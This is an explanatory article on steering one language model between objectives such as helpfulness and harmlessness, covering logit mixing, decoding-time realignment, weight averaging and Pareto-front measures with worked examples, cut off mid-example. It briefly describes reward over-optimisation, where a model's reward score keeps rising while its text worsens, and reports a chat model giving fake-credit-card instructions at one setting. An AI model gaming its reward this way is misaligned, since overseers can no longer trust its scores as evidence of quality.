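# Steering one language model between several objectives: controlled decoding, prompt prefixes and averaged weights

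## What it means to steer one model between objectives

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it further to make its answers helpful, harmless, accurate, brief or whatever else a product needs. These qualities conflict, and people who use the same model want different balances between them. Ordinary training fixes one balance before release, while multi-objective steering techniques let a user or an application set the balance for each request. Researchers mostly call this subject multi-objective alignment. Much of its mathematics comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, an older field in which a system learns by trial and error from several rewards.

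An *objective* is one quality the model should show, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. These two can conflict, for example when a user asks about popular manipulation techniques in marketing. In *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, Karouzos and Aletras (2026) put that question to an adjustable version of Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, which they had trained for this purpose. Between answers, they changed only the importance of helpfulness relative to harmlessness.

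| Weight on helpfulness | The answer | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A refusal, with an offer of ethical marketing strategies | 4.7 | 10.6 |
| 0.5 | An account of scarcity and urgency, with a warning that fake countdown timers are deceptive | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| 1 | An account of price anchoring, with a remark on transparency | 8.0 | 7.8 |

Each answer could suit someone. A homework service for children might want the refusal, a shop owner who wants to stay honest might want the warning about timers, and a lecturer on consumer psychology would probably find the last answer more useful than either. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) give a similar example, a question about animals to hunt for fun. Their model's answers range from a plain list, through a list with a reminder about licences and local law, to a flat refusal.

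### How training builds in a balance

Text reaches a language model as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For the text so far, the network's last layer produces one raw score, a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes that layer as a linear map from the model's internal representation to the vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

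$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Adding 1 to one token's logit multiplies its odds against each other token by about 2.7, so anyone who can change the logits can steer the text without retraining the model.

None of this says which responses are good. For that, developers train a *reward model*, a model that scores responses on one objective. They usually start from a language model and replace the layer that outputs logits with one that outputs a single number. The training data are human choices. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early example, people picked the best of four responses to the same input. The common form now uses pairs. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model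 for All*, write the quantity to maximise as the average of

$$\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^w) - r(x,y^l)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y^w$ the response that people preferred, $y^l$ the one they rejected, and $\sigma$ a function that squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A score difference of 1 then means a predicted 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response. Only differences enter the formula, and nothing ties the units of one reward model to those of another. A harmlessness score of 7.8 is therefore not "about as much" as a helpfulness score of 8.0.

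Lambert calls the reward signal at best a proxy and warns that training can over-optimise it, so that the score keeps rising while the text stops improving or gets worse. This matters for nearly everything published on steering, because most of the scores come from reward models rather than people, as do those in the marketing example.

The usual guard against over-optimisation is to keep the trained model close to its starting point. That starting point, the model before reward training, is the *reference model*, and the *KL penalty* is a term that penalises distance from its output distribution. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the objective as

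$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big) \Big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes drift from the reference model. In practice the software estimates the penalty token by token, as $\beta$ times the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. If the trained model gives a token probability 0.4 and the reference model gives it 0.1, the difference is about 1.39, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty reduces the reward by about 0.14 for that token. The 2019 work already used such a penalty. The objective has an exact solution, and the theory of mixing output probabilities builds on it.

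Changing all of a model's parameters is expensive, and many of the experiments on steering avoid it with *adapters*. An adapter is a small set of added low-rank weights, known as LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which developers train while the base model stays frozen. A layer with weight matrix $W_0$ becomes

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

where $B$ is tall and thin, $A$ is short and wide, the rank $r$ is their shared inner dimension and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, $W_0$ holds about 16.8 million numbers and a rank-8 adapter holds 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Since the adapter is a separate object, one can store several for the same base model, swap them, or add them together in chosen proportions.

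### Preference weights and the Pareto front

A user with several reward models can state the balance between objectives as *preference weights*, which are non-negative numbers, one per objective, that sum to one. The *weighted reward* is the sum of the objectives' rewards, each multiplied by its preference weight: $r_w = \sum_m w_m r_m$. Weights of (0.8, 0.2) make the first objective count four times as much as the second, at least if the two reward scales are comparable.

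The marketing answers show how much that "if" matters. At equal weights, the refusal has a weighted reward of 7.65 and the answer about price anchoring has 7.9. The answer about scarcity, which the model actually produced at equal weights, has the lowest, 5.75. This is one response to one prompt, so it is weak evidence about the model in general. Karouzos and Aletras rescaled each reward within groups of sampled responses during training, so they never optimised exactly this weighted sum of raw rewards.

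One result *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The answer about price anchoring dominates the one about scarcity, scoring 8.0 against 5.7 on one objective and 7.8 against 5.8 on the other. It does not dominate the refusal, which has a higher harmlessness score. The *Pareto front* is the set of trade-offs in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. A result that maximises a weighted reward with all weights above zero must lie on the front, because improving one objective without worsening the others would have raised the sum. Lee and colleagues point out that if a weight is zero, the result may not lie on the front, since the ignored objective may still be able to improve without the others getting worse.

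Nobody knows the true front for a real language model. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, note that a better starting model, better data or a better algorithm could move it, so a front is defined only relative to a training procedure. Published "fronts" show the best points that a particular method reached. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) attributes the conflict between objectives to the prompt, which it says limits the combinations of rewards that any response can reach. If that is right, part of the apparent trade-off inside the model comes from the prompt.

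### The expensive benchmark

The most direct way to offer many balances between objectives is *per-preference training*, which uses a separate training run for every setting of the preference weights, each maximising its own weighted reward. Researchers call this multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback (MORLHF). Because it needs no assumption about how models combine, they use it as the benchmark for methods that need less compute.

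This approach requires many training runs. If the weights vary in steps of 0.1, two objectives give 11 settings, three give 66, four give 286 and five give 1,001. A coarser grid would need fewer runs, but Rame and colleagues argue that small changes in preference can change the best solution a great deal, so in practice one needs a network for nearly every preference. Each network also takes up storage and needs maintenance. Lee and colleagues used eleven runs to trace a single two-objective front, which took roughly eleven times the GPU hours of their own single-model method.

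A second weakness of per-preference training is that even the best policy for a weighted sum of rewards may not earn those rewards in proportion to the weights. He et al. tested this kind of training on a toy task in which an agent earns one reward for catching fish and another for gathering wood. They trained separate agents with weights from 0.1 to 0.9, and one objective dominated the solutions. Suppose the agent can reach any split of ten items between fish and wood. A weight of 0.51 on wood then makes all wood the best policy, and a weight of 0.49 makes it all fish. He et al. wanted rewards in the same proportions as the preference weights, which is a stricter demand than maximising the weighted reward. Papers disagree about whether a method "follows" a preference partly because some researchers mean that it matches these proportions and others mean that it maximises the weighted reward.

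### Where a preference can enter

The methods that need less compute train one adjustable model or a few *experts*, which are copies of the model, each fine-tuned for one objective or one fixed mix of objectives. These methods apply the preference through the output probabilities, the prompt, or the network's weights (its parameters, not the preference weights).

Two kinds of method act on the output probabilities. *Logit mixing* chooses each token from a weighted combination of several models' next-token scores. *Reward-guided decoding* shifts a frozen model's next-token probabilities with a reward model or a value model, which predicts the reward still to come. *Prefix conditioning* instead trains a model to follow preference weights or target scores written in its prompt, such as Lee and colleagues' "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." Two other kinds of method act on the parameters. One averages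 several experts into a single model, called a *soup*. The other mixes *jointly trained adapters*, which learn together under changing mixtures so that training optimises the mixtures themselves.

*Rewards-in-Context* (2024), which introduced a form of prefix conditioning, observes that the training needed to cover many preferences grows with the number of preferences when each is trained for separately, and with the number of rewards when weights are averaged into soups. Its own method trains one model.

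### Good trade-offs and dependable control

A method can fail in two ways. Its trade-offs may be poor, so that another method does better on both objectives. Or its trade-offs may be good but hard to reach, because changing the preference weights barely moves the result or moves it the wrong way. *Conditional Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) describes fixing the first problem as pushing the front out and fixing the second as stretching it. The second problem is a lack of *steerability*, which is how far and how dependably results move in the requested direction when the preference weights change.

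High scores and a well-spread front do not always occur together in experiments. *MATO* (2026) varied the weights on helpfulness and humour in steps of 0.2 and scored the results with reward models. Per-preference training, *Rewards-in-Context* and a logit-mixing method gave smooth, well-spread fronts but generally lower scores. Stating the preference in a prompt to a model with no special training gave high scores but a badly spread front.

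Four measures make this precise, and a small invented example shows how they work. Suppose a method runs at four settings, with the weight on objective 1 rising each time, and its mean scores on the two objectives are:

| Setting | Objective 1 | Objective 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A (lowest weight on objective 1) | 1 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| D (highest weight on objective 1) | 4 | 1 |

The first step is to find the *non-dominated points*, those that no other point of the same method dominates. B dominates C because B scores 3 on both objectives and C scores 2 on both. The sweep's other points, A and D, are non-dominated, as is B, so three of the four points remain. Moving between any two of these three gains on one objective and loses on the other.

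*Hypervolume* is the area (with more objectives, the volume) of scores that the method's points dominate, measured from a fixed reference point. With (0, 0) as the reference, each point covers the rectangle between itself and the origin, and the hypervolume is the total area of these rectangles, counting overlaps once. The covered height is 4 between 0 and 1 on objective 1, 3 between 1 and 3, and 1 between 3 and 4, so the hypervolume is 4 + 6 + 1 = 11. C adds nothing to this total.

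The *span* is the difference between the highest and lowest mean score on an objective across the tested preference weights. In the table, it is 4 − 1 = 3 for each objective. A *reversal* occurs when an objective's mean score falls as its preference weight rises. Objective 1's scores are 1, 3, 2, 4, so it has one reversal, between B and C. Objective 2's weight rises from the bottom of the table to the top, and its scores in that order are 1, 2, 3, 4, so it has no reversals.

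No single measure shows how well a model can be steered. A model that returned (3, 3) at every setting would have a hypervolume of 9 and no reversals, but its spans would be zero, so the user would have no control. If results A, B, C and D came in the order B, A, D, C, the hypervolume would still be 11 and the spans 3, but each objective would have two reversals. Span also doesn't distinguish movement towards bad results from movement towards good ones, and a fall of 0.001 adds as much to the reversal count as a fall of 1.

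All four are normally computed from averages over many test prompts, which can hide the results on a single prompt. In the marketing example, the harmlessness score fell from 7.8 to 5.8 when the weight on harmlessness rose from 0 to 0.5, but Karouzos and Aletras found no such reversal for the same model over the whole test set.

Hypervolume also depends on the reference point. Measured from (1, 1), the invented sweep has a hypervolume of 4, all of it from B and none from the two extreme settings. Hypervolumes from different papers are therefore comparable only if the scorers and the reference point match. Rame and colleagues instead measure the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower numbers are better in their results.

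## Theory: mixing the output probabilities of several models

The exact optimum of reward minus a KL penalty takes only a few lines to derive. Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. A model that gives response $y$ the probability $\pi(y)$ scores

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big]$$

Consider the distribution that multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and then rescales the results to sum to one:

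$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}$$

Solving this for $r(y)$ and substituting it into the score gives

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every model. The KL divergence is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum, and any other model falls short of it by $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. Adding one point to a response's reward multiplies its odds under $\pi^*$ by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 at $\beta=1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$.

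Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, note that the formula is intractable because $Z$ is a sum over every possible response. Developers therefore train a network to approximate $\pi^*$. If this expert is perfectly trained, solving the formula for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Anyone with the expert and its reference model can then compute the reward differences between responses to the same prompt without the reward model.

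### From several experts to a weighted reward

Suppose expert $i$ is the optimum for reward $r_i$, and all the experts share a reference model and a value of $\beta$. Raise each expert's probability to the power of its preference weight $w_i$ and multiply the results:

$$\prod_i \pi_i(y)^{w_i}\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\sum_i w_i}\,e^{\sum_i w_i r_i(y)/\beta}\;=\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r_w(y)/\beta}$$

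The last step holds because the preference weights sum to one. After rescaling, the right-hand side is the optimum for the weighted reward $r_w$. So for any preference weights, the weighted geometric mean of the experts' distributions is the model that training for those weights would ideally produce, and obtaining it takes no further training. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum, which is why the practical version adds the experts' weighted logits. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) built multi-objective decoding (MOD) on this result in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*.

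Suppose three responses, A, B and C, have equal reference probabilities, and $\beta=1$. The first objective gives them rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0, and the second gives 0, 1.5 and 2. A is excellent only on the first objective, C is excellent only on the second, and B is good on both. With equal preference weights, the weighted rewards are 1, 1.5 and 1.

| Distribution | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert for objective 1 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
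| Expert for objective 2 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Geometric mean of the experts | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| True optimum for the weighted reward | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Plain average of the probabilities | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

The geometric mean matches the optimum exactly and makes B clearly the most likely, though neither expert gives B a probability above 0.35. Averaging the probabilities is the same as tossing a coin to choose which expert to sample from, so it can never give B a higher probability than the larger of the two experts' values.

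*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same two mixtures without mentioning rewards. It looks for the distribution $\Phi$ that is closest to all the experts. Minimising the weighted sum of $\mathrm{KL}(\Phi\|\pi_i)$ gives the geometric mean, and reversing the divergence gives the plain average. The geometric mean is consensus-seeking, since a response gets probability zero if any single expert gives it probability zero, while the average keeps every response that any expert might produce.

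This result assumes that all experts share the same $\beta$. If their penalties differ, the exponent becomes $\sum_i w_i r_i/\beta_i$, so at equal weights the reward of an expert with $\beta=0.05$ counts twice as much as that of one with $\beta=0.1$. Doubling the scores of one reward model has the same effect.

### Why the experts need the penalty

At $\beta=0.1$, the first expert in the example chooses A with probability 0.993, B with probability 0.007 and C with probability about $2\times10^{-9}$. The second expert has the probabilities of A and C swapped. The exact geometric mean of the two distributions gives B a probability of 0.987, while their plain average gives it 0.007.

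Recovering B this way depends on the experts' very small probabilities being accurate. Suppose the first expert gives C a probability of one in ten thousand instead of two in a billion, and the second makes the same error on A. Someone using either expert alone would probably not notice, but the geometric mean would then give B a probability of only 0.25, less than A or C.

In the limit as $\beta$ approaches zero, the first expert always chooses A and the second always chooses C. The product of their probabilities is then zero for every response, so it can't be rescaled to sum to 1. No other way of combining the experts would help, because both would be unchanged if B's reward on each objective were 0.5 instead of 1.5, which would make B the worst compromise rather than the best.

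Shi and colleagues give a similar example with four responses and generalize it to a theorem. They allow any penalty of the form $\beta\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,f\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$ with $f$ convex, which includes the KL penalty when $f(u)=u\log u$. The result depends on whether $f$ is a *barrier function*, one whose derivative does not exist at zero. For the KL penalty, the derivative $\log u+1$ goes to $-\infty$ as $u$ approaches zero, so the optimum gives some probability to every response that the reference model can produce.

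The chi-squared penalty, $f(u)=(u-1)^2$, lacks this property. With $\beta=0.5$, the first expert's probabilities are 0.58, 0.42 and exactly 0. These would be the same whether C's reward were 0.25 or minus 100, so C's reward can't be recovered from them. Total variation distance has the same problem.

The theorem covers every method that uses only the reference model, the experts and the preference weights, including weight averaging and logit mixing. If the penalty has no barrier, then for any such method and any shortfall, however large, there are rewards over four or more responses on which the method does worse than some other policy by at least that much. This is a worst-case result and does not show that such rewards are common. It does give a reason to use the KL penalty besides limiting over-optimisation, because the penalty also keeps the experts informative enough to combine.

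### The guarantees for multi-objective decoding

If the barrier function $f$ is also smooth and strongly convex, its derivative $f'$ has an inverse. Shi and colleagues use $f'$ to convert each expert's probability ratio into a reward, average the rewards using the preference weights, and use the inverse to convert the average back into a probability ratio. They describe this as applying the Legendre transform, a tool from convex optimisation that rewrites a convex function in terms of its slope.

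The constant $Z$ remains an obstacle, and they avoid it by changing the problem. Instead of asking for a whole distribution, they ask for one response, the one with the highest reference probability among all those whose weighted reward reaches some threshold. Their key theorem is that the response maximising

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,(f')^{-1}\Big(\sum_i w_i\,f'\Big(\frac{\pi_i(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big)\Big)$$

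solves this problem for a certain threshold. The proof is by contradiction. Up to a fixed rescaling of the reward, the expression is the reference probability multiplied by an increasing function of the weighted reward. If another response had a higher reference probability and at least as much weighted reward, it would have a higher value too, and the first response would not have been the maximum.

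With the KL penalty, the expression reduces to $\prod_i\pi_i(y)^{w_i}$, and the reference model drops out. The user does not choose the theorem's threshold, which is the weighted reward of the highest-scoring response. The theorem therefore guarantees only that no other response is both more probable under the reference model and at least as well rewarded.

Real experts are never exactly optimal, so Shi and colleagues also bound the damage from imperfect ones. Write $p_i$ for the ideal expert and $\pi_i$ for the trained one. There are two conditions, which must hold for every expert and every prompt:

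- The log-probabilities of $p_i$ and $\pi_i$ differ by at most $\mathcal{L}$ on every possible response.
- The divergences $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi_i)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|p_i)$ are both at most $C$.

The mixture of the trained experts then falls short of the optimum by a KL divergence of at most $2e^{C}\mathcal{L}$. Multiplying this bound by $\beta$ converts it to units of reward.

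In the three-response example at $\beta=1$, $C=0.4$ is large enough to cover experts whose log-probabilities are off by up to 0.1, and the bound is about 0.30. At $\beta=0.1$, $C$ must be about 7.2 even for ideal experts, and the bound becomes roughly 2,800 times $\mathcal{L}$, which is too large to give any practical assurance.

Shi and colleagues argue that $C$ is small in practice because developers penalise drift and stop training early. This is only partly convincing, because the training penalty limits $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, while the condition concerns $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi_i)$, and the two can differ greatly. For the experts at $\beta=0.1$, the first is about 1.1 and the second about 7.2. It is also hard to keep $\mathcal{L}$ small for long responses, since an error of 0.01 per token, always in the same direction, adds up to 3 over 300 tokens.

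The analysis is also *tabular*: it treats a model as a table with a separate, freely adjustable probability for every response to every prompt. A neural network computes all its probabilities from shared parameters, so training on one prompt changes the answers to others, and the network may be unable to represent the ideal expert. The bound takes $\mathcal{L}$ as given, and the theory does not predict how large it will be after an ordinary training run. For experts that developers trained to imitate examples, without any reward, Shi and colleagues have to assume that the imitation implicitly maximised a reward.

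### Whole responses and single tokens

The mixtures so far have been over complete responses. Language models generate one token at a time, so the usual shortcut is to take the geometric mean of the next-token probabilities and rescale at every step, which produces a different distribution over complete responses.

A two-step example shows why. Two experts each assign probability 0.5 to *a* and 0.5 to *b* as the first token. After *b*, their distributions over the second token are identical. After *a*, the first expert assigns 0.99 to *c* and 0.01 to *d*, and the second does the reverse. Token-by-token mixing at equal weights starts with *a* half the time, because both experts give it probability 0.5.

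The exact mixture assigns weights to complete responses. The two responses that start with *a* each have weight $0.5\times\sqrt{0.99\times0.01}\approx0.05$, for a total of about 0.10, while those that start with *b* have a total weight of 0.5. After rescaling, the exact mixture starts with *a* only 17% of the time. Each expert readily starts with *a*, but the two prefer different continuations, so any complete response that starts with *a* is unlikely under one of them.

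The exact rule for the next token contains a factor that the shortcut leaves out:

$$\pi_w(y_t\mid y_{<t})\;\propto\;S(y_{\le t})\prod_i\pi_i(y_t\mid y_{<t})^{w_i},\qquad S(y_{\le t})=\sum_{z}\prod_i\pi_i(z\mid y_{\le t})^{w_i}$$

Here $z$ runs over all the ways to finish the response. $S$ equals 1 if the experts assign the same probability to every $z$, and it shrinks as their probabilities diverge. In the example, $S$ is 1 after *b* and 0.199 after *a*. Leaving $S$ out lowers reward minus penalty by about $0.30\beta$, and ten such forks in a row would lower it by ten times as much.

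Researchers in reinforcement learning studied this problem before it came up in language models. In *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018) studied agents that are rewarded during training for keeping their behaviour varied, which plays a similar mathematical role to the KL penalty. They found that adding two such agents' estimates of future reward is over-optimistic, because it assumes that both can achieve their best results simultaneously. They proved that subtracting a particular correction recovers the optimum. For text, without discounting of later rewards, the correction is $-\beta\log S$, or 1.61 for token *a* at $\beta=1$. The correction must be learned as a function of the preference weights, which Hunt and colleagues say gets much harder with more than two objectives.

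*Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2018) bounds the overestimate by the divergence between the agents' future behaviour. The divergence between deterministic agents is infinite unless they are identical, so experts with very weak penalties are poor candidates for step-by-step mixing too.

Chan and colleagues demonstrated the gap in real text with GPT-2, a small and very old model. They combined its predictions after "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", aiming for physicists who are also authors. Token-by-token mixing gave relatively too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan", because a bland opening such as "a" is likely after either prompt. They then scored 200 completions under a prompt that asked for a favourite physicist and author. Those scores correlated at 0.958 with the whole-response mixture and 0.090 with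 the token-by-token mixture. One pair of prompts can't show how often the gap matters, and the predictions after these two prompts may differ more than those of two experts with a common reference model.

The same paper uses *sequential Monte Carlo* to approximate the exact mixture. The software extends many partial responses in parallel, gives each a weight that corrects for the shortcut, and periodically drops those with low weights and copies those with high ones. With 1,000 partial responses in the two-step example, about 500 would start with *a*. At the next step, each of their weights falls to 0.199, which reduces their share of the total weight to the correct 17%.

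The method converges to the exact mixture as the number of partial responses approaches infinity. Chan and colleagues used ten in their main experiments, which measured accuracy on tasks such as arithmetic and database queries. For the geometric mean, closer approximations mostly had higher accuracy. The experiments did not test whether closer approximations also give better control over conflicting objectives.

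The gap between whole-response and per-token methods exists even for a single model. Its output becomes more predictable if we raise the probabilities of whole responses to a power, or if we lower the sampling temperature, which raises each token's probability to a power. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that the two methods differ. In a two-token example from *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), answers that begin with a token whose continuations are uncertain have a total probability of 0.213 under the whole-response method and 0.308 under the per-token method. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that existing samplers fail to reproduce the whole-response distribution accurately on realistic compute budgets. Exact mixing of several experts may face the same problem, because its target distribution is no simpler.

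### Mixing an expert with its reference model

The same algebra can change the strength of the KL penalty after training. Liu and colleagues call this decoding-time realignment, or DeRa. Suppose the expert $\pi^*$ is the optimum for penalty $\beta$, and a user would have preferred the penalty $\beta/\lambda$. That optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)/\beta}$. Replacing $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ with the ratio of the expert to the reference model, which is the same up to a constant, gives

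$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\Big[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big]^{\lambda}=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1-\lambda}\,\pi^*(y)^{\lambda}$$

The token-by-token version adds $\lambda$ times the expert's logits to $(1-\lambda)$ times the reference model's. $\lambda=0$ gives the reference model and $\lambda=1$ gives the expert. $\lambda=0.5$ corresponds to a penalty twice as strong as in training, and $\lambda=2$ to one half as strong. For the first expert in the three-response example, $\lambda=2$ changes the probabilities from 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08 to 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, exactly what training with $\beta=0.5$ would give. The token-by-token version requires running both models for every token.

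DeRa also combines with logit mixing. If $h_i$ are the experts' logits and $h_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model's, then

$$h_{\mathrm{ref}}+\lambda\sum_i w_i\,(h_i-h_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

gives separate control over the balance between objectives, through $w$, and over how far the model moves from its starting point, through $\lambda$.

One can check DeRa's token-level shortcut directly by retraining a model with a different penalty and comparing the results. Liu and colleagues did this for summaries of Reddit posts, with values of $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 10, and used another language model, PaLM 2, to judge the summaries on 1,000 posts. The mixed and retrained models generally had similar win rates, even for $\lambda$ above 1. So the gap between mixing and retraining can be small in practice, at least when one expert is mixed with the model it came from. Two experts with opposed objectives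 may well differ more in how they would continue a response.

Large values of $\lambda$ do cause problems in other tasks. When Liu and colleagues asked a seven-billion-parameter chat model how to make a fake credit card, it gave instructions at $\lambda=0$ and a firm warning at $\lambda=1$, but by $\lambda=10$ its words were running together. When the task was to rewrite arguments as prose, $\lambda=5$ produced verbatim copying and stray characters. They attribute the copying to over-optimisation, which a weaker penalty would make more likely anyway. Extrapolation also magnifies mistakes, since at $\lambda=10$ an error of 0.5 in one of the expert's logits becomes an error of 5. *DeRaDiff* (2026), which applies the method to diffusion models, likewise found values between 0 and 1 the most stable.

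## Theory: averaging weights and conditioning a single network

Mixing output probabilities requires running every expert for every token. Averaging the experts' parameters produces one network, which costs no more to run than a single expert. Developers fine-tune one expert per objective from the same starting model, then choose mixing coefficients $\lambda_i$, which are non-negative and sum to one, and build the soup

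$$\theta_\lambda=\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i$$

Averaging two good sets of weights could easily produce a bad one, because a network's output is a non-linear function of its parameters. Rame and colleagues, who named the method rewarded soups, justify it with two working hypotheses. They support these with experiments and prove them approximately for a simplified case.

### The two hypotheses

*Linear mode connectivity* holds if, for every objective $k$ and every choice of coefficients,

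$$R_k\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i\Big)\;\ge\;\sum_i\lambda_i R_k(\theta_i)$$

where $R_k(\theta)$ is the mean score on objective $k$ of the model with parameters $\theta$. Suppose the helpfulness expert scores 8 on helpfulness and the harmlessness expert scores 4. Their equal average must then score at least 6 on helpfulness, and a similar condition applies to harmlessness. Tossing a coin for each request to decide which expert answers it would score exactly 6, so connectivity means that the soup is at least as good as a random choice between experts.

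The other hypothesis, *Pareto optimality*, is that the soups cover the whole Pareto front as the coefficients vary. If this is true, then for any preference weights, some soup maximises the weighted reward, but the hypothesis does not identify its coefficients. Rame and colleagues either set the coefficients equal to the preference weights or try several on validation prompts and keep the best.

### Why the experts need a shared start

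Two networks can compute the same function with different parameters. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves the output unchanged, but averaging the original with the reordered copy mixes unrelated neurons. Networks trained from scratch generally lack linear mode connectivity. Fine-tuning from a common pre-trained model avoids the problem because each neuron mostly keeps its role. Researchers have also tried matching the neurons of separately trained networks before averaging, which Rame and colleagues describe as only moderately successful so far.

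Shi and colleagues give an example using attention, the part of a language model that determines how much each position in the text draws on the others. An attention layer uses one matrix to compute a query vector $q$ and another to compute a key vector $k$, and scores a pair of positions by the product $q\cdot k$. Flipping the signs of both matrices leaves every score unchanged, since $(-q)\cdot(-k)=q\cdot k$. But if we average a model with its flipped copy, using coefficients of $\lambda$ for the original and $1-\lambda$ for the copy, each score is multiplied by $(2\lambda-1)^2$. At $\lambda=0.8$, each score falls to 36% of its original value. At $\lambda=0.5$, every score is zero, and the layer attends equally to all the positions it can see.

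They tested this with two T5-large models, one tuned for relevance and the other for factuality. Soups and logit mixing performed comparably at first, but soups did noticeably worse after the signs in the last two layers of one model were flipped. The flip doesn't change that model's outputs, so it can't affect logit mixing, which uses only the outputs. Ordinary fine-tuning is very unlikely to reverse a whole matrix, so the experiment mainly shows how much soups depend on the models starting from the same weights.

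A shared start also tends to keep the experts' parameters close together. A network is nearly linear in its parameters over a small enough region, so averaging parameters is almost the same as averaging outputs. If the outputs are logits, a soup of close experts therefore approximates logit mixing, and thus the geometric-mean solution. Rame and colleagues show that the error from averaging parameters instead of outputs shrinks with the square of the distance between experts. Their argument doesn't establish how far apart experts can be before the approximation becomes poor, but soups still worked on two tasks when they doubled the training length.

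### What the proof for quadratic rewards assumes

The theoretical support for the two hypotheses comes from replacing each reward with a quadratic function of the parameters, which is a reasonable approximation only near the experts. In the simplest version, each reward peaks at its own expert and falls off equally in every direction:

$$R_i(\theta)=R_i(\theta_i)-\eta_i\,\|\theta-\theta_i\|^2$$

The curvature $\eta_i$ says how quickly the reward falls. Setting the derivative of the weighted reward to zero shows that the optimum for preference weights $w$ is a soup with coefficients

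$$\lambda_i=\frac{w_i\eta_i}{\sum_j w_j\eta_j}$$

The right coefficients therefore equal the preference weights only if the objectives in use have equal curvature. Suppose a model has a single parameter $t$ and rewards $R_1=-4(t-1)^2$ and $R_2=-(t+1)^2$, so the experts are at $t=1$ and $t=-1$. With equal preference weights, the formula gives expert 1 a coefficient of $2/(2+0.5)=0.8$, so the optimum is at $t=0.8-0.2=0.6$.

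| Model | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | Weighted reward at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1, $t=1$ | 0 | −4 | −2 |
| Expert 2, $t=-1$ | −16 | 0 | −8 |
| Equal average, $t=0$ | −4 | −1 | −2.5 |
| Optimum, $t=0.6$ | −0.64 | −2.56 | −1.6 |

Both hypotheses hold in this example. The equal average scores −4 and −1, above the −8 and −2 that connectivity requires, and it lies on the Pareto front because moving $t$ in either direction lowers one of the rewards. But it is optimal for a user who puts a weight of 0.2 on objective 1, not 0.5. A user who wants equal weights would do better with expert 1 alone.

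Whether this is a fault depends partly on the reward scales. Multiplying $R_1$ by four moves the optimum but leaves the expert for $R_1$ at $t=1$, so the equal average stays the same. If the factor of four is an arbitrary choice of scale in the reward model, $t=0$ may be closer to what the user meant. If it reflects how much the user cares about $R_1$, the developer has to find the coefficient of 0.8, for instance by searching on validation prompts.

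With more parameters, the average may not be on the front at all. Take two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and the rewards

$$R_1=-4(a-1)^2-(b-1)^2,\qquad R_2=-(a+1)^2-4(b+1)^2$$

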